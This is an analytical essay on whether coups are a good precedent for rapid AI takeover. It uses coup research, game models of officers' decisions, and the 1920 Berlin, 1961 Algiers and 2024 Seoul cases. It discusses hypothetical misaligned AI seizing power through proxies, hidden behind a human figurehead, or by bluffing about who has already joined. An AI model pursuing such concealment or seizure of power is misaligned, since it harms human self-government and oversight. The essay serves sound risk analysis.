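# Where the Coup Analogy for Rapid AI Takeover Holds and Where It Breaks

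## What a coup is and what the analogy claims

A coup d'état is the sudden and illegal removal of a government by people who already hold positions inside the state, most often army officers. Some coups take only hours, and most shed no blood. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat coups as a precedent for a rapid seizure of power by AI systems, which has never happened. They reason that if a few officers can capture a country in a day, then a large number of AI agents (programs that pursue goals independently) could do the same, and probably faster. Whether the history of coups supports this reasoning depends a good deal on what counts as a coup, and political scientists define the word more strictly than most people who borrow it.

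### The definition and its edges

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) compared 14 earlier studies of coups and then settled on their own definition. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by "the military or other elites within the state ..." to remove the chief executive.

Much of that wording serves to exclude cases. The target has to be the chief executive. When military pressure forced the Argentine cabinet to resign in 1959, President Frondizi stayed in office, so it was not a coup. The act has to be illegal, so a Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008 was only applying pressure. The act also has to be visible, though nobody has to die. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression.

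The people attempting a coup must also belong to the state apparatus they are turning against its leader, though they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted one in 1962 and failed because he lacked support in the army. This requirement distinguishes a coup from a revolution, in which the mass of the population overthrows the government, and from a civil war, in which large armed groups that may have no tie to the government fight it. It also rules out invasions by a foreign army, so Powell and Thyne leave out the fall of Uganda's Idi Amin, whom the Tanzanian military drove out in 1979. They do count Iran in 1953 because Iranians overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, although the coup would probably not have happened without the CIA.

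Other events are easily mistaken for coups. Powell and Thyne reviewed 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists and found that roughly 810 did not meet the definition. Of those, 153 were insurgencies, 43 were popular protests, and 167 involved no open challenge to the executive. Someone who cites the historical record of coups in an argument about AI may therefore be citing a fair number of events that were not coups.

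Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, even if they lose it a day later. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for only three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is "somewhat arbitrary", but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got the government they wanted, since plotters nearly always claim to want democracy and nobody can check. They still use the rule. When they added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026 to their online data, they entered it provisionally and promised to code the outcome within a week.

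Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, trace the word "coup" to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for drastic acts *by* princes in defence of the common good. Something of that sense survives in the self-coup, where a leader already in office grabs powers that the law denies them. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, but writers on AI often include them. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought divides coups into military coups and "executive" coups, which are self-coups. His best example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that had become, in most observers' eyes, an authoritarian country by 2020. A process that takes years is no evidence about what can happen in an afternoon, so only sudden coups can serve as precedents for *rapid* takeover, though "coup" may be a good word for the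 slower kind too.

### What coup-makers inherit

The strategist Edward Luttwak's 1968 definition, which Powell and colleagues reprint, more closely describes how a coup works. The plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to cut the government off from the rest. The *state apparatus* is the ministries, army, police, courts and services through which a government acts, including the people who staff them. Luttwak's plotters take over this apparatus while it is still running, without building any of it or defeating most of it.

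It keeps running only with *compliance*, which means that subordinates carry out orders, whether from belief, habit, fear or interest. A customs officer who despises the new president but still collects the duties is complying. *Legitimacy* is the belief, among the governed and the state's own staff, that a ruler has a right to their obedience. A new ruler can manage without much of it for a while, though Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

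*Recognition* means that other governments treat the new ruler as the government of the state, which brings embassies, loans and a seat in international bodies. *Consolidation* is the slow process of turning a seizure of power into lasting rule over the following weeks and years, which the seven-day rule does not measure.

### AI takeover and AI-enabled coups

*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity, against human wishes and for their own ends. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a person or small group seizes power using AI that obeys them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the human-led kind but treats the two threats as closely alike. In both, people build superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. It does so for itself if it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, or for a small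 group if that group controls it.

A human coup can also turn into an AI takeover. A would-be ruler might stage a coup with AI that only seems loyal and hold power until the AI pushes them aside. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a president who believes he has made a robot army loyal to himself but is actually laying the groundwork for an AI takeover.

An AI takeover resembles a coup at the moment of seizure, but less so before it. A human coup leader has a public face, very often an office, and sometimes a legal claim to command, all of which the AI lacks. An American president, for example, is commander-in-chief before any plotting starts. Someone persuaded by an argument about AI-enabled coups should therefore find it rather less persuasive about AI takeover, unless it also explains how the AI could make up for lacking these advantages.

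### Who makes the comparison

The idea is at least a decade old. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote that people have staged coups through "relatively simple operations" that a malevolent AI could easily carry out, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could stage several coups at once. The passage is a few sentences long and cites no particular coup.

In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". The word "coup" is more a label here than an argument, and the reasoning would be just as strong or weak without it. In Cotra's story, many copies of one model are already driving the world's science and technology forward when they turn on their makers, and no group of colonels has ever been in that position.

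In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) relies much more on history, giving a historical precedent for each of six catastrophic risks. For "sudden loss of control", which Chin equates with AI takeover, the precedent is Chile.

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent in the congressional elections of March 1973, but six months later he could still do little to stop the armed forces from defecting. The dictatorship that followed lasted seventeen years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin concludes that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with hostile aims, and that this is hard to prevent and hard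 to reverse. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole Chilean coup, but finds it conceivable that an autonomous, misaligned AI could one day orchestrate a similar event "through remote coordination". The situation would be worse if there were few warning signs and the AI's power grew rapidly.

Chile is good evidence that a coup can be fast and hard to undo, but poor evidence for the part of an AI takeover that would be new. Chile's own military removed Allende, and it had barracks, a chain of command and soldiers who were used to taking orders from those officers. Chin replaces all this with remote coordination, without explaining whom the AI would coordinate or why they would go along. Chin's model of sudden loss of control also describes a different kind of event from the Chilean coup. In the summary of that model, a superintelligent AI makes its own weapons and drones and human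 extinction follows, with no seizure of a government in between.

### The argument, step by step

None of these works sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Small groups have seized whole states, sometimes within hours.
2. They managed it because they moved fast and took control of a few points on which the rest of the state depended.
3. AI agents are faster than human plotters and better coordinated, or soon will be.
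4. Therefore AI agents could seize a state in the same way, and perhaps go on to seize power over humanity.

The history in step 1 is sound but incomplete. Forethought writes of coups that succeeded with "just a few battalions", provided those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. That condition is important because a group looks small if one counts only the people who started the coup and leaves out the far larger number who stood aside or fell in line. The type of state also matters, since coups are very rare in robust democracies, as Davidson points out. And each of these coups captured one country, whereas AI takeover means power over everybody.

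Step 2 infers causation from a sequence of events. Plotters do move fast and occupy radio stations and ministries, but these moves may work mainly by persuading other soldiers that the coup has already won, as the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues. If so, moving just as fast without persuading anyone would achieve very little.

Step 3 is the easiest to accept. Forethought expects advanced AI to run in millions of copies or more, each able to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. But faster thinking speeds up only the parts of a coup that are limited by thinking. If a coup depends on a garrison commander's agreement, it still has to wait for the commander to decide. Similarly, perfect coordination among the AIs doesn't by itself win over any soldiers. The step also assumes that all the copies have the same goal.

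To get from there to step 4, an AI has to be able to act from inside the state, as coup-makers do by Powell and Thyne's definition. An AI that directs events from a distance has no rank or office. It resembles the CIA in 1953 more than it does the Chilean generals, since it depends on local people to overthrow the government. An AI that already ran parts of a ministry or an army would be an insider of a sort, and the comparison gets stronger as governments hand over more of those jobs. Step 4 also assumes that an AI would need to seize a state, which is far from obvious.

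### Six questions for any such claim

Readers can test a claim about coups and AI with six questions. The first questions cover what human coup-makers need, and the later ones cover ways an AI might do without it.

1. *Why do people fall in line with a coup?* If speed does it, AI agents have a plain advantage. If soldiers fall in line because of what they believe about other soldiers, speed is useful only so far as it changes those beliefs.
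2. *Would the staff of the state obey?* A captain who follows a general is following someone whose rank the captain already accepts. A claim about AI has to supply something that does the work of rank.
3. *Could the rule last?* Holding on for seven days is enough for Powell and Thyne's data. The Chilean junta lasted 17 years, and for that it needed consolidation and a working state.
4. *Could proxies stand in?* A proxy is a person or group who acts locally for a sponsor who stays in the background. Iran in 1953 shows that this can work for a foreign government, and the online version of Powell and Thyne's rule already counts power that the perpetrators' "agents" hold.
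5. *Could machines replace the staff?* Where robots and software do the work of soldiers and officials, there may be nobody left in a position to refuse, and most of what is known about human compliance stops applying.
6. *Does an AI need a state at all?* Human rulers want one because it collects taxes, pays soldiers and keeps the power on. A self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, might have no use for any of that, and then the history of coups would have little to teach about it either way.

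## Why small groups win coups, and whether speed is the reason

Small groups win coups because most of the army stands aside or joins in. *Seizing power* (Singh, 2014) compares three explanations for why it does, which treat a coup as a battle, an election, or what game theorists call a coordination game. These explanations have quite different implications for how much speed would help an AI.

### Battle, election or coordination game

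On one view, a coup is a battle that the stronger and more skilful side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, links this view chiefly to Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill. An AI that could plan faster than any general staff would be formidable in such a battle. Singh objects that both sides in a coup belong to the same country and hope to rule it, so neither wants to ruin it in a civil war. They avoid using much force, and they usually surrender or run when events turn against them.

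If a coup works like an election, the side that more officers agree with wins. Orbach, who has written a history of the plots against Hitler, heard another historian describe the attempt of 20 July 1944 as the last ballot in Nazi Germany, with only the generals voting. Singh doubts this view because most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana, who had taken part in several coups on one side or the other, said their political opinions had little to do with the side they chose. They backed whichever side looked more likely to win, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

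Good Authority, a site that reviewed the book, quotes Singh's definition of a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Driving on one side of the road is a simple example, since hardly anyone minds which side as long as everyone picks the same one. Officers in a coup do care which side wins, so Singh uses a game that theorists call the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different outing. Officers may disagree strongly about who should govern and still fear a split army more than they fear the wrong president. An officer who loathes the plotters may join them if everyone else seems to be joining, and a popular coup can collapse while its sympathisers wait for somebody else to act.

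The plotters' main task is therefore to convince others that the coup has already succeeded, so that they fall in line and the claim comes true. Singh calls this *making a fact*. *Seizing Power*, another review of the book (Sutton 2016), describes it as a bluff in which the plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has joined them, whether or not it has.

The bluff works best when it creates *common knowledge*, an idea Singh draws from Michael Chwe's work. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If a plotter telephones twenty garrison commanders one by one to say that the coup has won, none of them knows whether the other nineteen have heard or believed the news, so each has good reason to wait. If the plotter instead announces it on national radio, every commander knows that the others are listening.

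This helps explain why coup-makers try to seize radio stations so early, and Beth Rabinowitz counts that as one of the theory's strengths in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Singh also thinks the content of the message is very important. Plotters who use their airtime to justify themselves waste it, because the officers listening mainly want to know who has won. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, and Singh blames its failure on a garbled message.

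Some coups involve little more than an announcement. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who writes that plotters who have coordinated extensively in advance need no visible troop movements and can simply announce that they have taken power. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that Thailand's coup-makers used no tanks in May 2014.

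### How well the evidence supports Singh

Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Ghana had ten coups and attempts between 1967 and 1981. Singh reconstructed seven of them in detail and added the Soviet coup of August 1991.

The Soviet case is the most persuasive because the plotters looked stronger and still lost. Rabinowitz notes that all the high-level officers supported them and that they had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's camp ran a misinformation campaign that portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men whose officers and soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters lost confidence and became almost certain that their troops would disobey. They called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon after. The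 battle model has trouble explaining why they lost, since nobody had outfought them.

Ghana's failed coup of 1967 is harder to interpret. Singh says the plotters came close to winning because they created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Some middle-ranking officers who had stayed loyal to the government then confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh uses this case to support the theory, since the officers' loyalty seems to have mattered more than the plotters' messaging. Both have a point, because the confusion did keep senior officers from acting, as Singh would expect, but it did not stop the loyal middle-ranking officers.

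The statistical evidence is limited, despite the size of the dataset. According to Sutton, it relies on only two correlations: coups succeed more often when their leaders hold higher rank, and when earlier coups in the same country have succeeded. Singh thinks credibility explains both. A general's claim of victory is easier to believe than a captain's, and officers who have seen coups work expect the next one to work. But Sutton points out that generals may succeed more often simply because they control more troops.

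*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by who led them. Attempts led by elite officers, meaning service chiefs, defence ministers from the military, junta members and others already in the political leadership, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. Attempts led by officers outside that leadership, whom the paper calls combat officers, succeeded 29 percent of the time.

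Whether a coup leader counts as elite depends on political position as well as rank. Colonel Nasser led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954, but only the second counts as an elite coup, because by then he sat on the ruling junta.

Most majors and colonels fall into the group that usually loses coups, along with captains and sergeants, even though they command the units that do the fighting. They ought to do well if the number of troops at hand decided the outcome. Capozza (2026) goes further in *When Coups Win*, saying that the success rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. This fits Singh's theory better than the battle model, but it doesn't fully answer Sutton's objection, since an army chief can give orders to units that a colonel cannot.

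Orbach finds Singh's theory useful and generally valid, but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilian leaders. In July 1944 many German officers believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them, until they heard on the radio that Hitler was alive. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of the city centre, and some undecided officers seem to have begun to think the rebels would win. The coup was lost once the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

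The officers in both cases were still guessing what other officers would do, so Singh's basic account still holds. But their shared beliefs about Hitler and the emperor limited which guesses were plausible. Plotters can't make a claim come true by asserting it if their audience finds it unbelievable, and an AI that announced in its own name that it now governed the country probably wouldn't be believed.

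### Why "about half succeed" is no base rate

Roughly half of coup attempts succeed when plotters of all ranks are counted together. Singh counts 238 successes in 471 attempts, Powell and Thyne count 227 in 457, and Albrecht and colleagues count 229 in 477. Because this base rate combines all ranks, it doesn't mean that anyone who tries to seize a state has an even chance of succeeding.

Even for coups, the success rate isn't stable. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Pew Research Center (2017), using a different list, reported that only a quarter of the 24 attempts in the 2010s up to that point had succeeded. The rate also varies between countries. In the online study *coups and regimes*, Haiti has 9 successes in 13 attempts and Venezuela has none in 13.

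A more serious problem is which attempts get into the sample. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition, under which some part of the military, police or security forces must take part. If an outsider tried to take over a government and won over no one in these forces, Singh's data would omit the attempt rather than count it as a failure. Powell and Thyne worried about a milder version of this problem. Civilian members of a government often start a coup alone, and the army decides later whether it succeeds, so a dataset that covered only soldiers would be biased towards successes.

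Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that collapse early. In Japan in the early 1930s, a society of middle-ranking officers planned two coups but backed off each time when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed ready to resist. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot that nobody had begun to carry out. Powell and Thyne have good reasons for excluding such cases, but the effect on the success rate could be large. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that officers hatch 100 plots, give up or get caught in 80 of them, launch the other 20 and win 10. The success rate is then 50% if we count only attempts, but 10% if we count all plots.

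Capozza builds a theory on this kind of selection. Plotters wait, then move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore measures how good a chance they insist on, not how weak governments are. When a government becomes harder to overthrow, plotters wait longer and make fewer attempts, but those they make still succeed about half the time.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) describes much the same pattern, in which attempts have become rarer over the decades while the success rate has stayed comparatively stable. The theory would also explain why coups are so uncommon when they succeed so often. According to *coups and regimes*, there have been 491 attempts worldwide in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about 4 percent.

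By Capozza's reasoning, an AI's success rate would depend on what it stood to lose. If it had little to lose, perhaps because other copies would carry on, it might act at odds that no general would accept, and it would fail more often than generals do. If being exposed would end all its copies, it might wait for much better odds. There is no reason to expect a success rate of one half in either case.

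In Capozza's model, people influence a coup through arms, command and proximity, and adding more people who lack all three achieves nothing. Millions of copies of an AI would presumably also add very little to a coup unless they controlled weapons, held some authority or had access to people who did.

### One officer's decision

A small game shows what an officer has to believe before joining a coup. The officer thinks the coup will win with probability *p* and chooses between joining and staying loyal. The payoffs are illustrative, and different payoffs would change the thresholds.

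| | Coup wins | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 2 | −6 |
| Stay loyal | −3 | 0 |

Joining is worth 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to 8*p* − 6. Staying loyal is worth −3*p*. The officer does better by joining when 8*p* − 6 > −3*p*, or when *p* exceeds 6/11, about 0.55. An officer who thinks the coup has a 50 percent chance of success stays loyal, and one who thinks it has a 60 percent chance joins.

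Now suppose the officer knows that an AI is behind the coup and doubts its promises. A general who takes power will still need officers next year, so they have a reason to treat the helpful ones well. An AI that expected to replace its soldiers with machines would have no such reason. If joining the winner is worth −1 instead of 2, the expected value of joining is 5*p* − 6, and the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

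If joiners expect the same fate as resisters, joining a winning coup is worth −3. The expected value of joining is then 3*p* − 6, which is better than the −3*p* from not joining only if *p* is greater than 1. That is impossible for a probability, so nobody joins at any *p* below 1, even if the coup looks almost certain to win.

Threats don't solve this problem for the AI. Harsher punishment for resisters helps a coup if joiners are safe from it. In the original game, raising the penalty for staying loyal to a losing government from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold from 0.55 to about 0.43. But if the plotters have such a reputation for savagery that officers expect the harsher punishment whichever side they choose, the officers still have no reason to join. Capozza also finds a limit to terror, but for a different reason, because purges hurt the people who carry them out.

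An AI's involvement can put officers off only if they know about it. Officers who do not know that an AI is behind the coup play the first game, with its threshold of 0.55, because they expect from the AI's human figurehead what they would usually expect from a victorious general. An AI that needed soldiers would therefore have a strong reason to stay hidden.

So far *p* has been fixed, but it depends on what the other officers do. If they all join, the coup will almost certainly win, and joining is the best choice in the first game. If none join, staying loyal is best. Either outcome can sustain itself once the officers expect it, which is why a broadcast can tip an army from one to the other.

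Baker and colleagues use a technique called global games to work out which outcome to expect. In their model, a government's strength is the share of potential participants who must join for the coup to succeed. Each potential participant has a slightly inaccurate private impression of that strength, and joins if the government seems weak enough.

Consider an officer who is exactly undecided, in the case where these impressions are very nearly accurate. This officer has no idea whether most of the others have formed a more or a less favourable impression of the coup's chances, so every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. If the coup needs 45 percent of them to join, the chance of getting at least that many is 55 percent, which is just enough for an officer in the first game. If it needs more than that, the undecided officer stays loyal, the others reason in the same way,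 and the coup fails. The same calculation for the other payoffs gives this table:

| What a joiner expects if the coup wins | Payoff | The officer joins when *p* exceeds | The coup can win if it needs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward | 2 | 0.55 | 45% to join |
| Broken promises | −1 | 0.75 | 25% to join |
| The same fate as resisters | −3 | 1 (so never) | nobody to join |

Distrust of the claimant therefore protects many governments from a coup, rather than only making a few officers hesitate. A government that would fall to a trusted general with 40 percent of officers behind him would be safe from a distrusted AI. However, Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for global games' predictions about how people coordinate, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

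### What speed does in a coup

Successful coups are often fast, partly because the cooperation that lets a coup succeed also shortens it. When everyone goes along, a coup can be over within hours, and when people hesitate, it drags on and often fails. Fast coups would therefore tend to succeed more often than slow ones even if speed did nothing to help them win.

A better reason to think speed helps is that it denies the government's supporters the time to find each other and agree to resist. Loyal commanders, like rebels, don't want to act alone. While the plotters are persuading the army that they have won, the government is trying to persuade it that they haven't. If officers hear only the plotters' confident claim of victory for several hours, many will act on it.

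In two coups that Orbach describes, the other side got that time. The German plotters of 1944 failed to take the radio stations, and by late afternoon Goebbels was using the radio against them. In Tokyo the junior officers grew timid after their first attacks, the coup stalled, and the senior officers who had half supported them changed sides. But both coups lacked more than speed. A faster coup in Tokyo would still have faced an emperor whose orders even the rebels regarded as sacred.

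Silencing the other side has also become much harder. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the channel CNN Turk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, and tried to present the coup as already complete. But President Erdoğan, whom they had failed to kill, spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

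Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can't monopolise information and will have to compete with the government's version of events, as the Soviet plotters had to compete with Yeltsin's. On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* (2016), a radio programme made just after the Turkish coup attempt, warned that misreporting could determine whether a coup succeeds.

An AI might be very good at that kind of competition. It could follow thousands of channels at once, answer each new report within seconds, quickly notice which commanders had gone quiet, and make and revise plans almost instantly. These advantages affect what officers believe about each other, which matters most on Singh's theory. But the government could use AI for the same purpose, and a president whom the soldiers recognise may have less persuading to do.

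Coup plotters have to wait for commanders to decide and for soldiers to assemble and travel. Common knowledge also takes time, because officers need to both receive a message and see how others react to it. Suppose a coup takes ten hours, with the plotters spending two on planning and writing, and officers and troops spending eight on deciding and moving. An AI that did the planning and writing instantly would cut the coup to eight hours.

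In the worked game, speed can change the outcome only by changing *p*, the chance of success an officer gives the coup. An officer who puts that chance at 40 percent is no more willing to join because the message arrived sooner. Too much speed might even lower *p*. If a radio broadcast claims, five minutes after the first shots, that every garrison in the country has joined, officers who know how long garrisons take to decide will suspect a bluff.

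The slowest work usually comes before the day of the coup. The plotters De Bruin describes can take power with an announcement because they have already won over the people who could stop them. Albrecht and colleagues say elite officers are better able to coordinate, and these officers have often had years to learn which fellow officers they can trust. An AI could try to win over many officers at once, but each would still need time to decide whether to trust it, and any of them could report the plot.

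## Whether officials and soldiers would obey an AI's orders

Coup plotters can take the presidential palace by winning over enough officers. To run the country, they also need clerks, police and soldiers who took no part in the plot to carry out their orders. Successful plotters often get this obedience with so little effort that the need for it is easy to overlook, but an AI would also need some way to secure it.

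### The machine that coup-makers inherit

Luttwak's 1968 handbook, *Coup d'État*, traces the coup to the rise of the modern state, with its professional civil service and standing army. Where officials are the ruler's personal servants, anyone who wants power has to capture, kill or pressure the ruler, which Luttwak calls a palace revolution. Modern officials work for the state and keep their posts and files when governments change, so plotters can detach them from one set of leaders and put them under another.

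The size of the state also helps coup-makers. To function, a large bureaucracy has to divide its work among departments, each with a chain of command and standard procedures. Officials carry out an order if it comes from "the appropriate source, at the appropriate level". Luttwak compares this bureaucracy to a machine. Coup-makers use some parts of it to seize the levers that control the rest, which helps them only if the rest keeps responding.

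The obedience Luttwak describes depends on the source of the order, so an AI that controlled the top offices would not necessarily be obeyed by their staff. A colonel who displaces the army chief gives orders from an office that soldiers have obeyed all their working lives. An AI giving orders in its own name would be a new kind of source, and nothing in Luttwak's account suggests that officials and soldiers would obey it.

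Luttwak also thinks some states are much less machine-like than others. Ties of family, tribe or party can bind officials to a particular ruler. A later edition of the book cites Saudi Arabia, where a National Guard of about 125,000, drawn at least nominally from the royal family's Bedouin followers, outnumbers the regular army. In the most advanced countries, staff use their own judgement about which orders are proper, and Luttwak considers a coup there very difficult. That judgement would also make it harder for an AI to take over a rich democracy.

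### Why staff obey, and what an AI could offer them

People usually obey for several reasons at once, and an AI could supply some of these far more easily than others.

In Luttwak's account, officials and soldiers obey orders mainly because of the office held by the person giving them. A general obeys the defence minister because the law makes that person minister, whatever the general thinks of them. A government could lend an AI some of this authority, for example by telling a supply corps to follow the AI's schedule. But the soldiers would still be obeying the government, which could cancel the arrangement with one announcement. An AI that turned on its government would lose this authority when it needed it most, unless it could stop the announcement from getting through.

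An AI could use obedience from habit more easily than any other kind, because most of what a state does on any given day is routine. Officials who already pay the pensions a computer lists, or inspect the containers it selects, would probably go on doing so after a seizure of power, perhaps without noticing that anything had changed. But habit doesn't lead people to follow unusual orders, and a coup needs several of those. It can even be an obstacle, because an official who follows procedure will ask for the required signature or stated purpose.

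Threats of punishment work only if somebody will carry them out, and the people who would do so are usually officials or soldiers themselves. A dictator can threaten each police officer with punishment by the others, but the threat fails if many of them refuse at once. An AI might watch officials more closely than any secret police has, and could threaten them with exposure, which requires no jailers. But to arrest or shoot anyone, it would need people who already obeyed it or machines that could do the job.

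An AI with money could also appeal to people's interests. A bribe works even if the recipient doesn't know who is really paying. Promising a career is harder because, as in the officer's game, staff have to believe that the new ruler will still need them next year.

Finally, some staff obey because they agree with the ruler's aims. An AI could adopt aims that a faction already supports and argue for them well. But an officer who likes a policy may still object strongly to being ruled by a machine. The AI would do better acting through a human leader whom the faction trusts, but the staff would then be loyal to that leader rather than to the AI.

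Habit and money, which an AI could supply most easily, work best on people who don't know that they are helping with anything unusual.

### Berlin, 1920

On the night of 12 March 1920 a naval brigade of five or six thousand men marched on Berlin to overthrow the German republic. At one in the morning the defence minister, Gustav Noske, summoned the senior commanders and asked them to defend the government buildings. All but two refused to order their troops to fire on the rebels. The president and the Social Democratic ministers called a general strike, and at 6:15 they fled, about ten minutes before the brigade arrived. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

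The Kapp Putsch took the capital without resistance from soldiers. The army commands in the east accepted the new government, and most senior officials sympathised with it, though many kept quiet and waited to see who would win.

But Kapp could not govern. Several prominent conservatives turned down posts, and most civil servants refused to cooperate. Rank-and-file bureaucrats joined the strike, which grew to as many as 12 million workers. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, and military units there could communicate only by courier. The putschists promised elections, then threatened strikers with death, but neither had any effect. The putsch collapsed on 17 March, four days after the brigade arrived.

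The strikers and officials knew that the elected government still existed and wanted them to stop work. They risked their jobs and, if the threat to execute them was serious, their lives, though a regime that couldn't keep the electricity on could hardly have executed 12 million people. Sympathy from senior officials helped Kapp little, which suggests that agreeing with a new ruler gives people only a weak reason to obey when they doubt he will last.

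### Algiers, 1961

In Algiers the refusal came mainly from soldiers. In April 1961 four retired generals tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French Algeria. About 1,000 paratroopers took the strategic points of Algiers in three hours, and at 7 a.m. on 22 April a radio message announced that the army had seized control. The announcement was partly a bluff, because several other regiments had pledged support but took no active part. Their pledges seem to have reflected only their senior officers' views. The commanders in Oran and Constantine refused to join.

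At eight the next evening, 37 hours after the radio message, de Gaulle appeared on television in his wartime uniform. He forbade "any Frenchman, and first of all any soldier" to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard the speech on transistor radios and refused in large numbers to follow the coup, and some locked up their own officers. General Maurice Challe, one of the leaders, surrendered on 26 April.

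Most of the conscripts probably knew little beyond what they had heard on the radio. That was enough, because de Gaulle had forbidden them to obey and he far outranked the men giving the orders. Disobeying those men risked punishment by armed officers nearby, while de Gaulle was across the Mediterranean. But obeying had become dangerous too, and a military court later sentenced Challe to 15 years in prison.

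### Seoul, 2024

South Korea's case is the most useful of the three because the man giving the illegal orders already held the top office, so he should have been obeyed if office were enough to secure obedience. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, then sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to make him lift it. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* reports that two scholars who keep a database of coup attempts have recorded the episode as a self-coup attempt, so it falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition.

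Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes how a number of officers and officials responded to their orders:

| Who | The order | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the troops' helicopters needed to fly over Seoul | Let the helicopters through | Refused three times because nobody would clearly state their purpose |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Remove lawmakers from the Assembly | Told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |
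| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that this would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, an army corps' legal director | Set up a joint situation room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service | Help arrest politicians and others | Did not carry it out because it made no sense |
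| Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief | Send police to the Assembly and arrest lawmakers | Sent the police but didn't cooperate with the arrests |

The colonel's refusals delayed the helicopters by more than 40 minutes, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). That delay alone doesn't explain why South Korea's democracy survived. The helicopters arrived at 23:40 and the Assembly voted to lift martial law at 01:02, so the first troops still had 82 minutes to prevent the vote.

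The troops did not use the force that Yoon wanted. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), Yoon ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". The Diplomat reports that one brigade commander withheld live ammunition and told the troops to avoid contact with civilians. The head of the Capital Defense Command asked subordinates whether they could carry out the order, and they replied that even getting in was hard. The Korea Times (2024) reports that about 40 of that command's 200 troops entered the grounds and that none reached the main building. Yoon lifted martial law at 04:30.

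Many police and soldiers did obey, at least up to a point. Police blocked the Assembly, so some lawmakers had to climb the walls and others never got in. Some soldiers broke windows to enter the main building. Troops at the election commission took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. The court concluded that the vote had been possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police".

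The lawyers who refused knew the law, but the colonel in charge of the airspace refused knowing only that he could not get a clear answer. Small Wars Journal attributes the restraint of Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, to the danger of mass casualties, the legal risk to the soldiers and the lessons of Gwangju, where the army bloodily suppressed an uprising in 1980.

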